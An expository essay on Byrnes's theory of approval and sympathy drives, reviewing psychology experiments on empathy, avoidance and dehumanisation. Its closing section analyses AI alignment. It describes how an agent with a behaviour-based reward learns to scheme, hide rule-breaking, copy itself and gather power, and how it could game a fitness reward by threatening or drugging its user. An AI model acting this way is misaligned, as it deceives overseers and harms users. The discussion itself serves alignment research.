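In the second step, everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry with those who do things they dislike, so anger becomes a sign of what a person values. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris admires honesty. When Ella tells a lie, Carol can show anger and expect Doris to conclude that Carol values honesty too. The prospect of Doris's approval makes anger seem like a good idea, and Carol may even work herself up until she feels angry. The same reasoning applies if Doris admires a fashion, such as baggy jeans.

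The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how someone comes to count as an enemy, which Byrnes hadn't yet worked out in detail. The reply still answers the logical objection, because punishment can begin as an ordinary quarrel.

This account also suggests some tests. Young children should start punishing people who obstruct them before they start punishing people whose offences don't affect them. Adults should punish a stranger's offence more readily in front of someone who cares about the norm. Punishment in private would be harder to interpret, because Byrnes could say the punisher was imagining an audience.

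### Approval in the brain and online

Several experiments have examined whether the brain treats approval as a reward. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people who received money and, separately, signs that others thought well of them. The team's Japanese institute, NIPS (2008), reported that gaining a good reputation strongly activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those activated by money. In the commentary *For Love or Money*, Saxe and Haushofer (2008) noted that a companion paper by Zink and others also found a common reward signal for money and for social goods such as praise and status.

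A second experiment tested whether people act on the prospect of approval. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009), in *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, analysed data from 23 people who decided, for each of 78 real charities, whether to donate 500 yen (about five dollars) or keep it. They went through the list twice, once while two people on a screen seemed to watch their choices and once while they saw two empty chairs instead. The observers were actors in a recorded video who kept their faces neutral, so participants could expect approval but never saw any. At the end, one randomly chosen decision took effect.

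Participants donated 33.3 times on average with observers and 31.3 times without. The extra donations went mainly to charities they considered moderately important. They gave to the most important charities and withheld money from the least important whether or not anyone was watching. Before a decision to donate, the left ventral striatum was more active when observers were present.

The effect is real but small, about two extra donations in 78. Afterwards, 21 of the 22 people who answered said the observers had not influenced them. Anyone who thinks people deceive themselves would expect this, and so would Byrnes, who thinks the desire for approval is easy to miss. But with an effect this small, many of the 21 may have been right about most of their choices.

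As with the monkeys' reward areas, these responses don't show that the reward is inborn, since everyone has learned that a good reputation brings help, friends and sometimes money. The experiments also can't establish whether approval and sympathy share a circuit. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review, cites evidence that striatal activity also rises when people see someone else succeed. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* reports that a stronger response to gains in one's own reputation, relative to other people's gains, predicted heavier use of social media. People evidently differ in the balance between these responses, which Byrnes can explain by what has activated the circuit during their lives, and someone who believes in separate drives can explain by the strength of each drive.

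Social media provide far more data. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts to test whether people learn from Likes as animals learn from food. A model of trial-and-error learning described people's posting on Instagram well. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested whether habit also matters. They studied 2,696 users of Twitter (now X), then preregistered their plans and repeated the analysis on a second sample.

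The models predict how long a person waits before posting again. In a pure learning model, the wait gets shorter when recent posts have earned more Likes. In a pure habit model, people keep to their recent pace whatever the response. A model that combined the two fitted best, and also did better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People tended to post again slightly sooner after a post that earned more Likes than usual. The typical user averaged only about one Like per post, so many people were responding to very little approval. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women relied more on reward.

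This is consistent with Approval Reward, but other explanations are possible. During a football final, a fan may get more Likes than usual and also have more to say, without one causing the other. People may also want Likes because they help them reach a wider audience or sell something. Since a Like is a number on a screen, with no face or voice, it can work as Byrnes proposes only if the user has learned to think of the people behind it.

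### When nobody is watching

Izuma's participants donated to about 40 per cent of the charities when no observers were present and 43 per cent when they were, so visible onlookers account for only a small part of their generosity. However, their choices were never secret, because the experimenters could still record them.

Researchers often use a dictator game to reduce this problem. One player divides money with a stranger, who has no say. In anonymous versions, the stranger never learns who the giver was, and in the strictest ones the experimenter doesn't either. Some people still give. Byrnes would expect this, because he thinks a person who breaks a norm in secret still feels some discomfort, since the situation resembles earlier ones when others found out. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a huge spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately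 remove the anxiety.

But a gift in an anonymous game could also come from sympathy or habit, and habit may explain why some donors gave money away although the charity gained nothing. The amount people give in secret therefore can't measure their concern for imagined onlookers. Repeating the game many times would be more informative. Byrnes is confident that the discomfort restrains people in the short term, but he also sees reasons to expect them to break norms when they are sure of getting away with it. If people give because they imagine disapproval, they should give less as they learn that secrecy is complete. Giving out of sympathy for the stranger should change less.

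Some researchers have argued that even a picture of eyes makes people more generous, and Izuma and colleagues cite early experiments that found this in the laboratory and in everyday settings. The effect would fit Byrnes's theory, since a crude detector in the brainstem might respond to a picture before the rest of the brain dismissed it. But whether such pictures increase generosity is now disputed, so the effect is poor support for his theory. A failure to find it wouldn't refute the theory either, because a picture on a wall may stop attracting attention after a few seconds, whereas participants in the donation experiment believed that people were watching them.

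Power also affects the approval a person receives, and this matters even more for a very powerful machine. Byrnes points out that powerful people can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant to be around. People also flatter the powerful more, because an important person's approval is especially rewarding. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent, but on the few occasions when he has talked to famous people he admires, he felt an unusually strong urge to please them.

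His formula also implies that if other people's approval matters because they can affect our lives, it should matter less to someone whom nobody can affect. If a ruler's arousal when a subject looks at him falls from 0.9 to 0.3, his reward for the subject's approval and his penalty for the subject's anger both fall to a third of what they were. A dictator game gives the player a little of this power, because the stranger can't refuse or retaliate. But the game lasts a few minutes and the player then goes back to a life among equals, so it is weak evidence about someone who has been powerful for twenty years.

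### Autism, extraversion and the appeal to pity

Byrnes draws several predictions about personality from the theory, but he presents them as speculation and hasn't tested them. He expects people who are hard to arouse, such as extraverts, to care relatively more about status. He also suggests that sociopaths have very little Approval Reward because their arousal is so low.

These can both be true only if arousal does more than multiply the reward. Halving arousal in the formula would halve a person's rewards for sympathy and for approval alike, and the balance between them wouldn't change. Byrnes needs weak cues to drop out altogether. Suppose that another person has to raise someone's arousal to at least 0.2 before the circuit responds:

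| | Arousal at a distant voice | Arousal at eye contact | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.30 | 0.90 | Sympathy and approval |
| Half the usual arousal | 0.15 | 0.45 | Mostly approval |
| A fifth of the usual arousal | 0.06 | 0.18 | Neither |

With such a threshold, moderately low arousal leads to a love of status and very low arousal leads to indifference. To test this, researchers would have to measure arousal in response to both kinds of cue and compare it with how much people want status and how much compassion they feel. A correlation between extraversion and ambition wouldn't be enough, because sociable people have more opportunities to win admiration.

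The psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals to pity as a warning sign of sociopathy. Byrnes explains this by the sociopath's lack of Approval Reward. He suggests that most people dislike seeming pitiable to those whose respect they want, while a sociopath gets the benefits of pity without this discomfort. In 2026 he added that some sociopaths seem to lack a firm sense of self, which he would expect if self-image depends on imagined approval.

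Even if Byrnes is right about the motive, appealing to pity would often be a misleading sign of sociopathy. Suppose that 2 people in 100 are sociopaths, that all of them appeal to pity, and that one in ten of the others does so because of illness, grief or bad luck. Only about one in six of those who appeal to pity would then be a sociopath. Studies of psychopathy, a closely related condition, also leave it uncertain whether low arousal causes callousness. He assumes here that arousal magnifies social rewards but not drives such as hunger, which sociopaths would feel at normal strength.

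By contrast, he thinks many autistic people are easily aroused, so they react even to someone at the edge of their vision or a voice in another room, and find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. In his account, the circuit is therefore active mostly when others aren't thinking about them, so they have fairly typical compassion but a weaker wish for admiration.

The published evidence for his view is ambiguous. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* cites an experiment by Izuma and others in which people diagnosed with autism didn't show the usual response to a good reputation. The review attributes this to insensitivity to social rewards, a common kind of explanation that treats autism as a social deficit. But the same result could come from people who find attention overwhelming and have learned to avoid it. Byrnes cites autistic writers who describe eye contact as painfully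 intense, and someone who looks away for that reason may care very much what others think. An experiment that records only a missing response can't distinguish insensitivity from avoidance. It would help to measure arousal directly and to let autistic participants receive approval in a form they find comfortable, such as a written message. The message should leave them unmoved if they lack the reward, but they might come to value such messages with practice if Byrnes is right that avoidance has kept them from learning to want approval.

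One of Byrnes's readers, who is autistic, described the reverse of his prediction. She is extremely sensitive to other people's opinions of her but feels almost no concern when they are distressed. Byrnes guessed that she does feel sympathy but doesn't notice it, or that it was once so painful that she learned to avoid it. The reader thought there was some truth in both, and remembered finding empathy exhausting as a child. But she said that even then, other people's pain had upset her without making her want to help them.

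Byrnes applies the same reasoning to narcissistic personality disorder, which he thinks begins with an unusually strong reaction to being noticed. A person who finds the reaction pleasant comes to crave attention, while one who finds it overwhelming avoids attention and may develop autistic traits instead. Because this theory allows one cause to have two opposite effects, it needs an independent way to predict which will occur. Measuring children's arousal at eye contact, years before any diagnosis, might provide one.

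## How sympathy fails: avoidance, dehumanisation and misplaced concern

If Byrnes is right that a friend's distress acts as a punishment, the observer can end the punishment by helping, which also benefits the friend, or his brain can stop registering the distress, which relieves only him. He can often feel better just by thinking about something else, whereas a hungry man can't feed himself that way.

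A rough calculation illustrates why turning away is tempting. In the earlier example, the observer received a reward of −0.24 each time he noticed his unhappy friend. Suppose he notices him ten times while comforting him, for a total of −2.4, and each later thought of the friend, now fairly cheerful, brings +0.12. He needs twenty of these pleasant thoughts to offset the −2.4, even ignoring the effort of helping. If he turns away at once, he loses almost nothing, unless he keeps thinking about his unhappy friend. Ten such thoughts would also total −2.4, with no pleasant thoughts to offset them. Sympathy therefore leads to help more reliably when people can't control what they think about.

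### Five ways to stop noticing

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. Here they are applied to a factory owner and a worker in pain:

| Route | What happens to the owner | Effect on his sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Not attending | He takes the other staircase and thinks about lunch | Nothing triggers it |
| Not seeing a person | He looks at her and sees a machine running slowly | The conspecific flag stays off |
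| Seeing an enemy | He decides that she is a troublemaker | Her pain becomes mildly pleasant |
| Seeing someone unimportant | He barely reacts to her, because she can't affect his life | It becomes weaker |
| Believing she is fine | He tells himself that workers like her are used to it | She no longer seems to be suffering |

All of these can happen innocently. The owner may be busy, or the worker may hide her pain well. But Byrnes thinks people also drift into them because they bring relief. Suppose a woman hears that her brother is in debt again. She feels bad until it occurs to her that he rather enjoys the drama. Her brain treats the relief as a reward, so the thought comes sooner next time, without her ever deciding to deceive herself.

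Byrnes thinks the main puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and he suggests several reasons. People like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Anxiety can hold their attention on something unpleasant against their will. They may also love the person, or have an inborn drive to think about other people and spend time with them.

Nobody knows how strong these influences are, so the theory can fit both people who turn away and people who stay. Experiments are more useful if they show what people are trying to avoid and when they avoid it.

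### Choosing not to empathise

In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) repeatedly asked people to choose between two decks of cards, both of which led to a photograph of a person. Participants who chose one deck had to try to feel what the person was feeling and describe it, while those who chose the other had to stay detached and describe something external, such as the person's age and gender. Nobody asked them to help or give money.

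Across 11 experiments with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck about 36 per cent of the time, and the odds of choosing it fell by 2 per cent with each trial. In one experiment, which used hypothetical money, participants said how much they would have to earn from the detached deck to prefer it to $2 from the empathy deck. The average answer was $1.61, so they would have given up about 39 cents to avoid the empathy deck.

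People might avoid empathy because other people's suffering is unpleasant. If so, they should be glad to share a stranger's happiness. Cameron and colleagues tested this by comparing unhappy faces with happy ones.

| Unhappy expression used | Chose empathy for unhappy faces | Chose empathy for happy faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 41% | 34% |
| Anger, second experiment | 35% | 34% |
| Sadness | 37% | 38% |

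None of these differences was statistically significant. People avoided empathy about equally for both kinds of face, so a dislike of suffering can't be the main reason in this task. Cameron and colleagues think people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort, and particularly because they feel they are bad at it. The avoidance disappeared among participants who were told they were better at empathy than 95 per cent of other people. In two experiments, these participants chose the empathy deck 48 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 33 per cent for those told they were average.

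Later evidence for the role of effort is less clear. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a study of people with and without brain damage, found no reliable relationship between how effortful or unpleasant participants found empathy and how often they chose it. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* reports that people with other brain damage found the empathy deck more unpleasant than the detached one, but people with amygdala damage did not. Even so, those with amygdala damage were about as willing to empathise as others. This is further evidence that unpleasantness has little to do with the choice, although the groups had only 20 to 24 people each.

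Byrnes could reply that participants who pick the detached deck are declining a deliberate exercise rather than avoiding an involuntary reaction. Both decks show a face, so these participants still see the person, and any involuntary reaction has already begun. He could add that a photograph of a stranger may produce too little sympathy to be worth avoiding. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the best-known evidence of people avoiding empathy doesn't support his explanation. People also don't always avoid empathy. When Cameron and colleagues used short written stories in a supplementary experiment, people chose empathy more often than detachment for both good and bad events.

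A better test would let people choose whether to see the other person. Byrnes's account predicts that they would avoid a crying friend more than a laughing one, whereas an account based on effort predicts little difference.

### Choosing not to know

The experiment in Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, published in 2007, comes closer to this test, because participants could avoid finding out whether they had harmed anyone. One player chose between $6 and $5 for himself, and his choice also decided what a stranger received. The game had two versions:

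| | Player takes $6 | Player takes $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Stranger gets $1 | Stranger gets $5 |
| Interests agree | Stranger gets $5 | Stranger gets $1 |

When players knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 per cent gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get $5. Other players knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which one they were in, at no cost. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 per cent of this second group didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Of the players in this group whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, whether or not they clicked, 37 per cent made the fair choice.

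A player who simply dislikes leaving the stranger with $1 should click. Suppose that knowing he has done so feels as bad to him as losing $2. If he knows their interests conflict, taking $6 is worth only $4 to him, so he takes $5. If he clicks, he therefore gets $5 in one version and $6 in the other, an average of $5.50. If he takes the $6 without looking, there is an even chance that he has left the stranger with $1. If that chance bothers him half as much as knowing would, the $6 is worth $5 to him, which is less than the $5.50 he averages by clicking.

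He gains by staying ignorant only if the possible harm bothers him by less than 50 cents, half of what it should, given the odds. This may happen, for example, because the stranger's loss doesn't come to mind or because he assumes that the stranger did well. These are two of Byrnes's five routes, so the result fits Byrnes's view that sympathy depends on what a person has in mind. Another explanation, from Spiekermann, is that some people sincerely believe that fairness demands less of them when they don't know the consequences.

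The basic finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with folders instead of a button, so that looking and not looking took equal effort, and kept even the experimenters from knowing who chose what. The share of fair choices in a conflict fell from 78 per cent to 22 per cent, though only 27 people made decisions. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined many such experiments, with 6,531 participants in all, and found that 40 per cent of people avoided the information and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

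Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people looking for an excuse that lets them keep a good opinion of themselves. But Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, concluded from four studies with 4,626 participants that concern for image causes at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance in the usual game. In their control condition, a third person received the decision-maker's share, so the decision-maker could look and choose fairly without giving anything up. A wish to seem fair was therefore no reason to stay ignorant, yet many people still didn't look. Laziness, inattention and confusion may account for much of the avoidance that concern for image doesn't explain.

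Their comparison probably also limits how large a role sympathy can play. Someone who stays ignorant so that he can enjoy his extra dollar has no such reason when the dollar goes to someone else. But a dislike of learning that somebody must lose out could affect people in both conditions, so the limit isn't exact.

### Avoiding the person who asks

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman studied avoidance outside the laboratory in *Avoiding the Ask* (2017). Before Christmas, they placed Salvation Army collectors at one or both of the main entrances to a supermarket. The collectors either just rang a bell or also said "please give". When only one entrance had a collector, shoppers could easily use the other.

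Andreoni and colleagues report that hardly anyone avoided a charity collector who stayed silent, but between 26.2 and 32.6 per cent of people avoided one who asked for a donation. Very few people went out of their way to meet a collector. In an early version of the paper, based on more than 17,000 passings over four days, they report that asking raised donations by 75 per cent.

Andreoni and colleagues think shoppers know that a direct request will make them feel empathy and then give, so they avoid being asked. This fits Byrnes's prediction, because someone without sympathy would have little to avoid. But a silent collector with a bell also brings poor people to mind, and shoppers didn't go out of their way to avoid her. When she spoke, she was waiting for an answer and would see them refuse. A wish to avoid her disapproval explains the difference at least as well as sympathy for the poor.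 To separate the two, researchers could compare how much people avoid an unattended poster of a hungry child with how much they avoid a collector who asks for something trivial.

Disapproval could also help explain why people avoid other people's problems in general. The writer Jai gave the half-joking name "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" to the observation that people who get involved with a problem get blamed for not solving it completely, even if they made it better, while people who did nothing escape criticism.

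Byrnes traces this to sympathy. If Alice is abroad and doesn't help Bob, onlookers can't tell from her absence whether she cares. But if she is dealing with Bob while he suffers, they can see whether she drops everything to help. They have learned from experience that people who do so make good friends, so if Alice stays relaxed, she seems like an enemy even if she has done Bob some good. Byrnes adds that she would escape blame if she gave everything she had and wept on television because it wasn't enough.

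If he is right, the wish for approval encourages people to help once they are visibly involved, but it also gives them a reason to avoid becoming involved. A shopper who uses the other door avoids both the appeal to her sympathy and any blame for refusing.

### People who help when they could leave

The strongest evidence against a purely self-protective account of helping comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson. To test whether people ever help for the other person's sake, he varied how easily they could get away from someone in need. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that Batson calls an act altruistic if its ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, not just to make the helper feel good. He defines empathic concern as an emotion directed at someone in need that matches how well or badly that person seems to be doing. It includes tenderness, compassion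 and sorrow, and the helper needn't feel exactly what the other person feels.

His experiments rest on a simple contrast:

| What the observer wants | Leaving is easy | Leaving is hard |
|---|---|---|
| To end their own distress | Leaves | Helps |
| The other person to feel better | Helps | Helps |

People high in empathic concern helped even when leaving was easy. *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents* cites similar findings that sympathetic people tended to help more, whereas people who felt personal distress (unease at someone else's trouble) helped no more than others, or even less, when they could escape.

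Robert Cialdini replied that these people might still be helping for their own sake. On his account, empathy makes them sad, and leaving removes the sight of suffering but not the sadness. Helping lifts their mood, so they help even when they are free to leave. The review *Why help others?* quotes Darwin's earlier suggestion that we relieve other people's suffering partly to relieve our own painful feelings.

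Byrnes's theory has something in common with both sides. Sympathy trains people through a reward in their own brains, as Cialdini might expect. But this training produces a desire for the friend to be well, and to desire something in Byrnes's sense is to want it for its own sake. When a woman with this desire considers leaving, her model of the world predicts that her friend will still be in pain, which makes leaving a bad plan. She could meet Batson's definition of an altruist even though her altruism began with rewards and punishments.

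The two accounts make different predictions over time. If relief is rewarding, a woman who often walks away and feels better should become more likely to walk away. If her concern doesn't depend on her own relief, repeated escapes shouldn't weaken it. An experiment with a single choice can't distinguish the accounts. The decline in Cameron and colleagues' card task looks like the first pattern, but fatigue or boredom would produce it too.

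Byrnes has other answers to Batson, some easier to test than others. One is that people keep thinking about the victim after they leave. Researchers could test this by telling some volunteers that if they leave, they will go straight to an absorbing game, and telling others that they will sit in an empty room. If people help because they expect to go on thinking about the victim, those who expect the game should help less.

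He could also say that people stay because they want approval. Hiding their decision from everyone would only partly test this, since he could say that they imagined an audience. But Gęsiarz and Crockett cite experiments in which people gave more money to someone they felt empathy for, even though this reduced the group's earnings and hurt their own reputation. Approval can hardly be the whole explanation there, unless they cared more about the approval of the person they helped than about everyone else's.

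Involuntary attention is the least convincing of Byrnes's answers. If anxiety keeps people's minds on a victim, those who feel the most personal distress should find it hardest to leave, yet they tend not to help when escape is easy. Byrnes might say that very high arousal is itself unpleasant, so an overwhelmed person wants to get away from the whole scene. This would also fit Lengersdorff's finding that men who were upset by other people's problems had a smaller advantage when choosing for someone else. But Byrnes would need to specify in advance how much arousal holds people's attention and how much drives them away, because otherwise his answer can explain both staying and leaving.

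Some evidence also suggests that infants don't start out avoiding victims. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds preferred the victim of an attack to both the aggressor and a neutral object, though they may not have understood that the victim was suffering.

### Seeing someone as less than a person

People often explain cruelty by saying that the cruel stopped seeing their victims as human. In Byrnes's theory, this means specifically that the observer sees the other person but the conspecific flag stays off, so the observer feels no sympathy. Byrnes suggests this can happen when the observer looks at a person's deformities instead of his face, or has a gut feeling that the person is an automaton without real desires.

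On this definition, dehumanisation is quite different from hatred. Spite also needs the flag to be on, so dehumanisation should produce indifference, as when a surveyor erases a village from a map without thinking about who lives there. A guard who humiliates a prisoner and watches his face for a reaction has not dehumanised him, because humiliation only works on someone who cares how others treat him.

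In many historical cases, sympathy probably failed by several routes at once. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of failed sympathy. But a slaveholder who flogged a man for insolence treated him as someone capable of insolence, so a missing flag can't explain the flogging. The slaveholder may have seen a slave as an enemy when the slave defied him, as unimportant when he didn't, and as a contented servant whenever the question of suffering came up.

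Byrnes's theory also implies that the flag should be hard to keep off at close range. The inborn detectors respond to crude cues, such as a face or a voice, whatever the observer believes about the person. A soldier at a checkpoint can't avoid those cues the way an official reading a list of names can. The Israeli and Palestinian adolescents' early response to the other side's pain fits this, because it suggests that they registered the other side as people. If that is typical, hostility between groups that meet face to face mostly works by changing who counts as a friend.

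The test with faint pulses of warmth, suggested earlier for the flag, could check this. People should miss as many pulses after seeing the face of someone they hate as after seeing any other face, but fewer after seeing someone they have truly dehumanised. Asking people whether they regard a group as fully human wouldn't be enough, because someone might say "no" as an insult, out of hatred, without describing how they perceive the group.

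### Concern for things that may not suffer

Sympathy can also arise when it shouldn't. Byrnes's simplest example is a person who tries to improve the welfare of teddy bears. A teddy bear has two eyes and a mouth, which may be enough to trigger a crude face detector. A child who has learned what a sad face looks like can also see sadness in a badly sewn toy.

Other cases are more controversial. Byrnes counts Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot, as a real-life example of misplaced sympathy. He also notes that campaigners for insect welfare are wasting their money if insects feel nothing, but he takes no position on whether insects have feelings. People disagree about which beings matter morally, so they also disagree about when sympathy is misplaced. The circuit's response can't settle these disagreements, because it depends on how something seems to feel.

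People avoid unhappy beings, but Byrnes struggles to think of real examples of people seeking out happy ones to sympathise with. He points out that people don't choose films in which the characters are happy and successful from beginning to end. Yet if a friend's joy is rewarding, one might expect people to seek out such feelings. A person could, for instance, imagine that his houseplants were delighted with him and enjoy their company all day.

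He thinks worry causes more of these errors than pleasure does. Someone who can't stop worrying that insects are suffering in enormous numbers may build up a story that would make sense of the fear, whether or not the story is true. Here involuntary attention increases her concern, whereas relief would have reduced it. Again, the theory needs a way to predict which effect will be stronger.

### Help that the other person doesn't want

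Even when the other person can certainly suffer, sympathy may lead to the wrong kind of help. A sociable man who feels sorry for a shy colleague might throw her a surprise party because he would love one and imagines that she would too. Byrnes expects such mistakes to be worst in people who pay little attention to others' reactions. The man could learn of his mistake from his colleague's face, but only if he looks at it and recognises the dismay behind her politeness. Otherwise he may believe she enjoyed the party and throw her another next year.

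Other people can also exploit sympathy. If Alice cares how Bob feels, Bob can influence her by being upset or pretending to be. Byrnes points out that this gives Bob an incentive to make himself feel upset as well as act upset, and real tears are presumably more convincing than fake ones. A child's crying may therefore be sincere even if she learned to cry because it gets her what she wants.

Suspicion is the obvious defence, but it will also lead Alice to dismiss some people who are telling the truth. Once she knows that some people fake distress, she can take comfort in thinking "he's only putting it on" about anyone whose distress is unpleasant to her. This is a version of believing that the person is fine. She feels the same relief whether or not he is faking, so the relief can't teach her to tell the difference.

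### The visible victim

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor guide to doing good. *Empathy at the Gates*, which reassesses the role of empathy in moral decisions, describes two common complaints, that empathy favours people close to us and that we feel little of it for victims we know only as statistics.

Byrnes's circuit should have both faults, because it favours friends and responds to one person at a time, with no term for the number of victims. Suppose a man sees an injured girl on the news. She is a stranger, so the friend-enemy parameter is only 0.2, but seeing her face gives him an arousal of 0.5, and she seems to feel terrible (−0.9). His reward is −0.09. He then hears that the same earthquake injured 10,000 others. He pictures no particular face, and if his arousal is 0.05, his reward is −0.009, a tenth of what it was for the girl.

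A reader of Byrnes's post asked why stage fright doesn't work the same way, since a large audience is usually more frightening than a small one. Byrnes answered that a speaker can look from one real face to the next, and each person may be judging him. A distant earthquake is several steps removed from anything that would trigger the inborn detectors. This implies that people should feel more compassion for a crowd of visible victims than for one, at least if they look at each victim in turn. If compassion didn't increase even then, the earthquake's distance wouldn't be enough to explain why compassion fails to grow with the number of victims.

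Experiments suggest that empathy can distort people's choices. Gęsiarz and Crockett cite work by Batson and others in which people favoured someone they felt empathy for over another person in greater need. In a game where each player can cooperate or cheat, people also kept cooperating with someone they felt empathy for after that person had cheated them. Byrnes agrees that sympathy can lead people to help one person in a way that harms another, or to make someone feel better now and worse later. For example, a parent who can't bear a child's tears may put off taking the child to the dentist until a bad tooth gets much worse.

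*Empathy at the Gates* defends empathy by arguing that people partly choose when to feel it. They feel more for relatives because they have more reason to make the effort, so the bias may come from their incentives rather than from empathy itself. Byrnes's theory allows for both causes, since people can direct their attention to distant victims, but the circuit will still respond more weakly to a number than to a face. Researchers could test how much each matters by paying people well to empathise with victims they know only as a statistic, then measuring how much of the gap in their willingness to help remains.

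Byrnes accepts most of Bloom's practical advice, including that people should be more impartial and weigh costs and benefits more often. But he disagrees with Bloom's claim that the "rational compassion" Bloom recommends is unrelated to the empathy Bloom criticises. Byrnes thinks a principle such as preventing suffering wherever it occurs appeals to people largely because sympathy, along with the wish for approval, has made the thought of less suffering seem good. Someone without either might understand the calculation of costs and benefits but see no reason to act on it.

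### Comfort against people's wishes

If sympathy responds to how people seem to feel, their wishes count only so far as they affect those feelings. Byrnes concludes that sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into an experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions, even if he has said he doesn't want to go. It also gives them some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into his drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle she finds meaningful. Byrnes compares this to hedonic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering.

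The formula supports this. Suppose a man who hates the idea of the machine is distressed for an hour while his friends push him in, then seems delighted for the rest of his life. His friends get an hour of negative reward followed by decades of positive reward. Their objection that the delight isn't real would affect the circuit only if it changed how they imagine he feels.

Most people are nevertheless horrified by the idea of drugging a friend. Byrnes thinks sympathy does give them a reason to do it, since they would like to see him happy, but that the wish for approval usually outweighs this. They imagine the friend finding out and hating them, or others condemning them.

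History could help to test this explanation. If approval is what protects people's wishes, the protection should fail when respected people approve of overriding those wishes. Byrnes mentions lobotomies, in which doctors once cut connections in the front of psychiatric patients' brains. A doctor whose colleagues admired the operation could satisfy his sympathy and win approval at the same time. But the doctors may have misjudged how their patients felt, or wanted them to be less trouble, so these cases don't show that sympathy was the motive.

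In a controlled test with smaller stakes, researchers could ask people whether to give a stranger a pleasant experience that he has declined. They could vary whether he would ever find out and whether an onlooker favoured comfort or respect for his choice. In Byrnes's account, people should override the stranger's wishes more readily when the onlooker favours comfort and the stranger will never know. If most people refuse under all conditions, even after long experience of complete secrecy, they probably value other people's choices for some reason other than the wish for approval.

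## What would happen if an artificial agent had these drives

In Byrnes's account, the wish for approval is the main thing stopping people from drugging an unhappy friend against his will. A machine with sympathy but no wish for approval might forcibly drug everyone. Byrnes considers this and other dangers in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which starts from an imagined emergency in which someone has worked out how the human cortex and related brain areas produce intelligence, has built an AGI that learns the same way, and asks him what reward function to write.

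In this scenario, the machine pursues its reward with complete indifference to people, and it lies and hides the evidence. It needs so little computing power that other groups will have similar machines within two years, and perhaps within months. Campaigns to halt the technology have failed. Byrnes thinks this would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans a little less hopeless than the rest.

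The scenario is hypothetical, and today's language models aren't a direct test of Byrnes's ideas, because they acquire their behaviour differently. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of human text, and its predictions then become its output. So it copies people more automatically than they copy each other, since in Byrnes's account people imitate others only when they want to. He therefore thinks language models pick up much of human kindness by imitation, without a reward function like ours.

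Byrnes grants in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. He takes no position on whether this would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect them to become AGI. If they do, his proposals may not apply to them.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

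A behaviour-based reward (Byrnes's term is "behaviorist") depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world around it, while a thought-based ("non-behaviorist") reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Sympathy Reward is thought-based, since a belief about a friend is enough to trigger it.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an agent with a behaviour-based reward will learn to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue goals its programmers would want to stop. During training, it sometimes breaks a rule in a small way and nobody notices. The shortcut works, so the agent learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good way to get what it wants. As it becomes more capable, it can hide larger breaches, until it copies itself across the internet and starts to gather money and power.

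Suppose that doing a task honestly earns a reward of 0.6, while cheating earns 1 if nobody notices and −5 if somebody does. If the programmers catch a fraction p of the cheating, its average reward is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 for doing a task honestly and an average of 1 − 6p for cheating, where p is the chance of being caught. Cheating then earns more unless the programmers catch at least one case in fifteen. They may manage that when the cheating is clumsy, but a capable agent can learn which tasks they check and cheat only when p is close to zero, so even a huge penalty makes little difference. If the agent also receives −0.5 whenever it believes it is deceiving someone, cheating earns at most 0.5, which is less than honest work earns, even if nobody could ever find out.

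A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts isn't automatically safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes believes it makes the problem worse. An agent may also learn to avoid forming beliefs it finds unpleasant, as people do when they look away from a suffering friend.

*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) is Byrnes's reply to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They suggest that programmers build rewards from measurable signals and adjust those rewards using feedback from users. If a man asked an agent to improve his fitness, its reward might depend on his heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes objects that the agent could earn more reward by threatening to kill him unless he exercises, drugging him to sleep, or attaching his step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward also depends on his satisfaction,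 the agent could force him to say he is satisfied.

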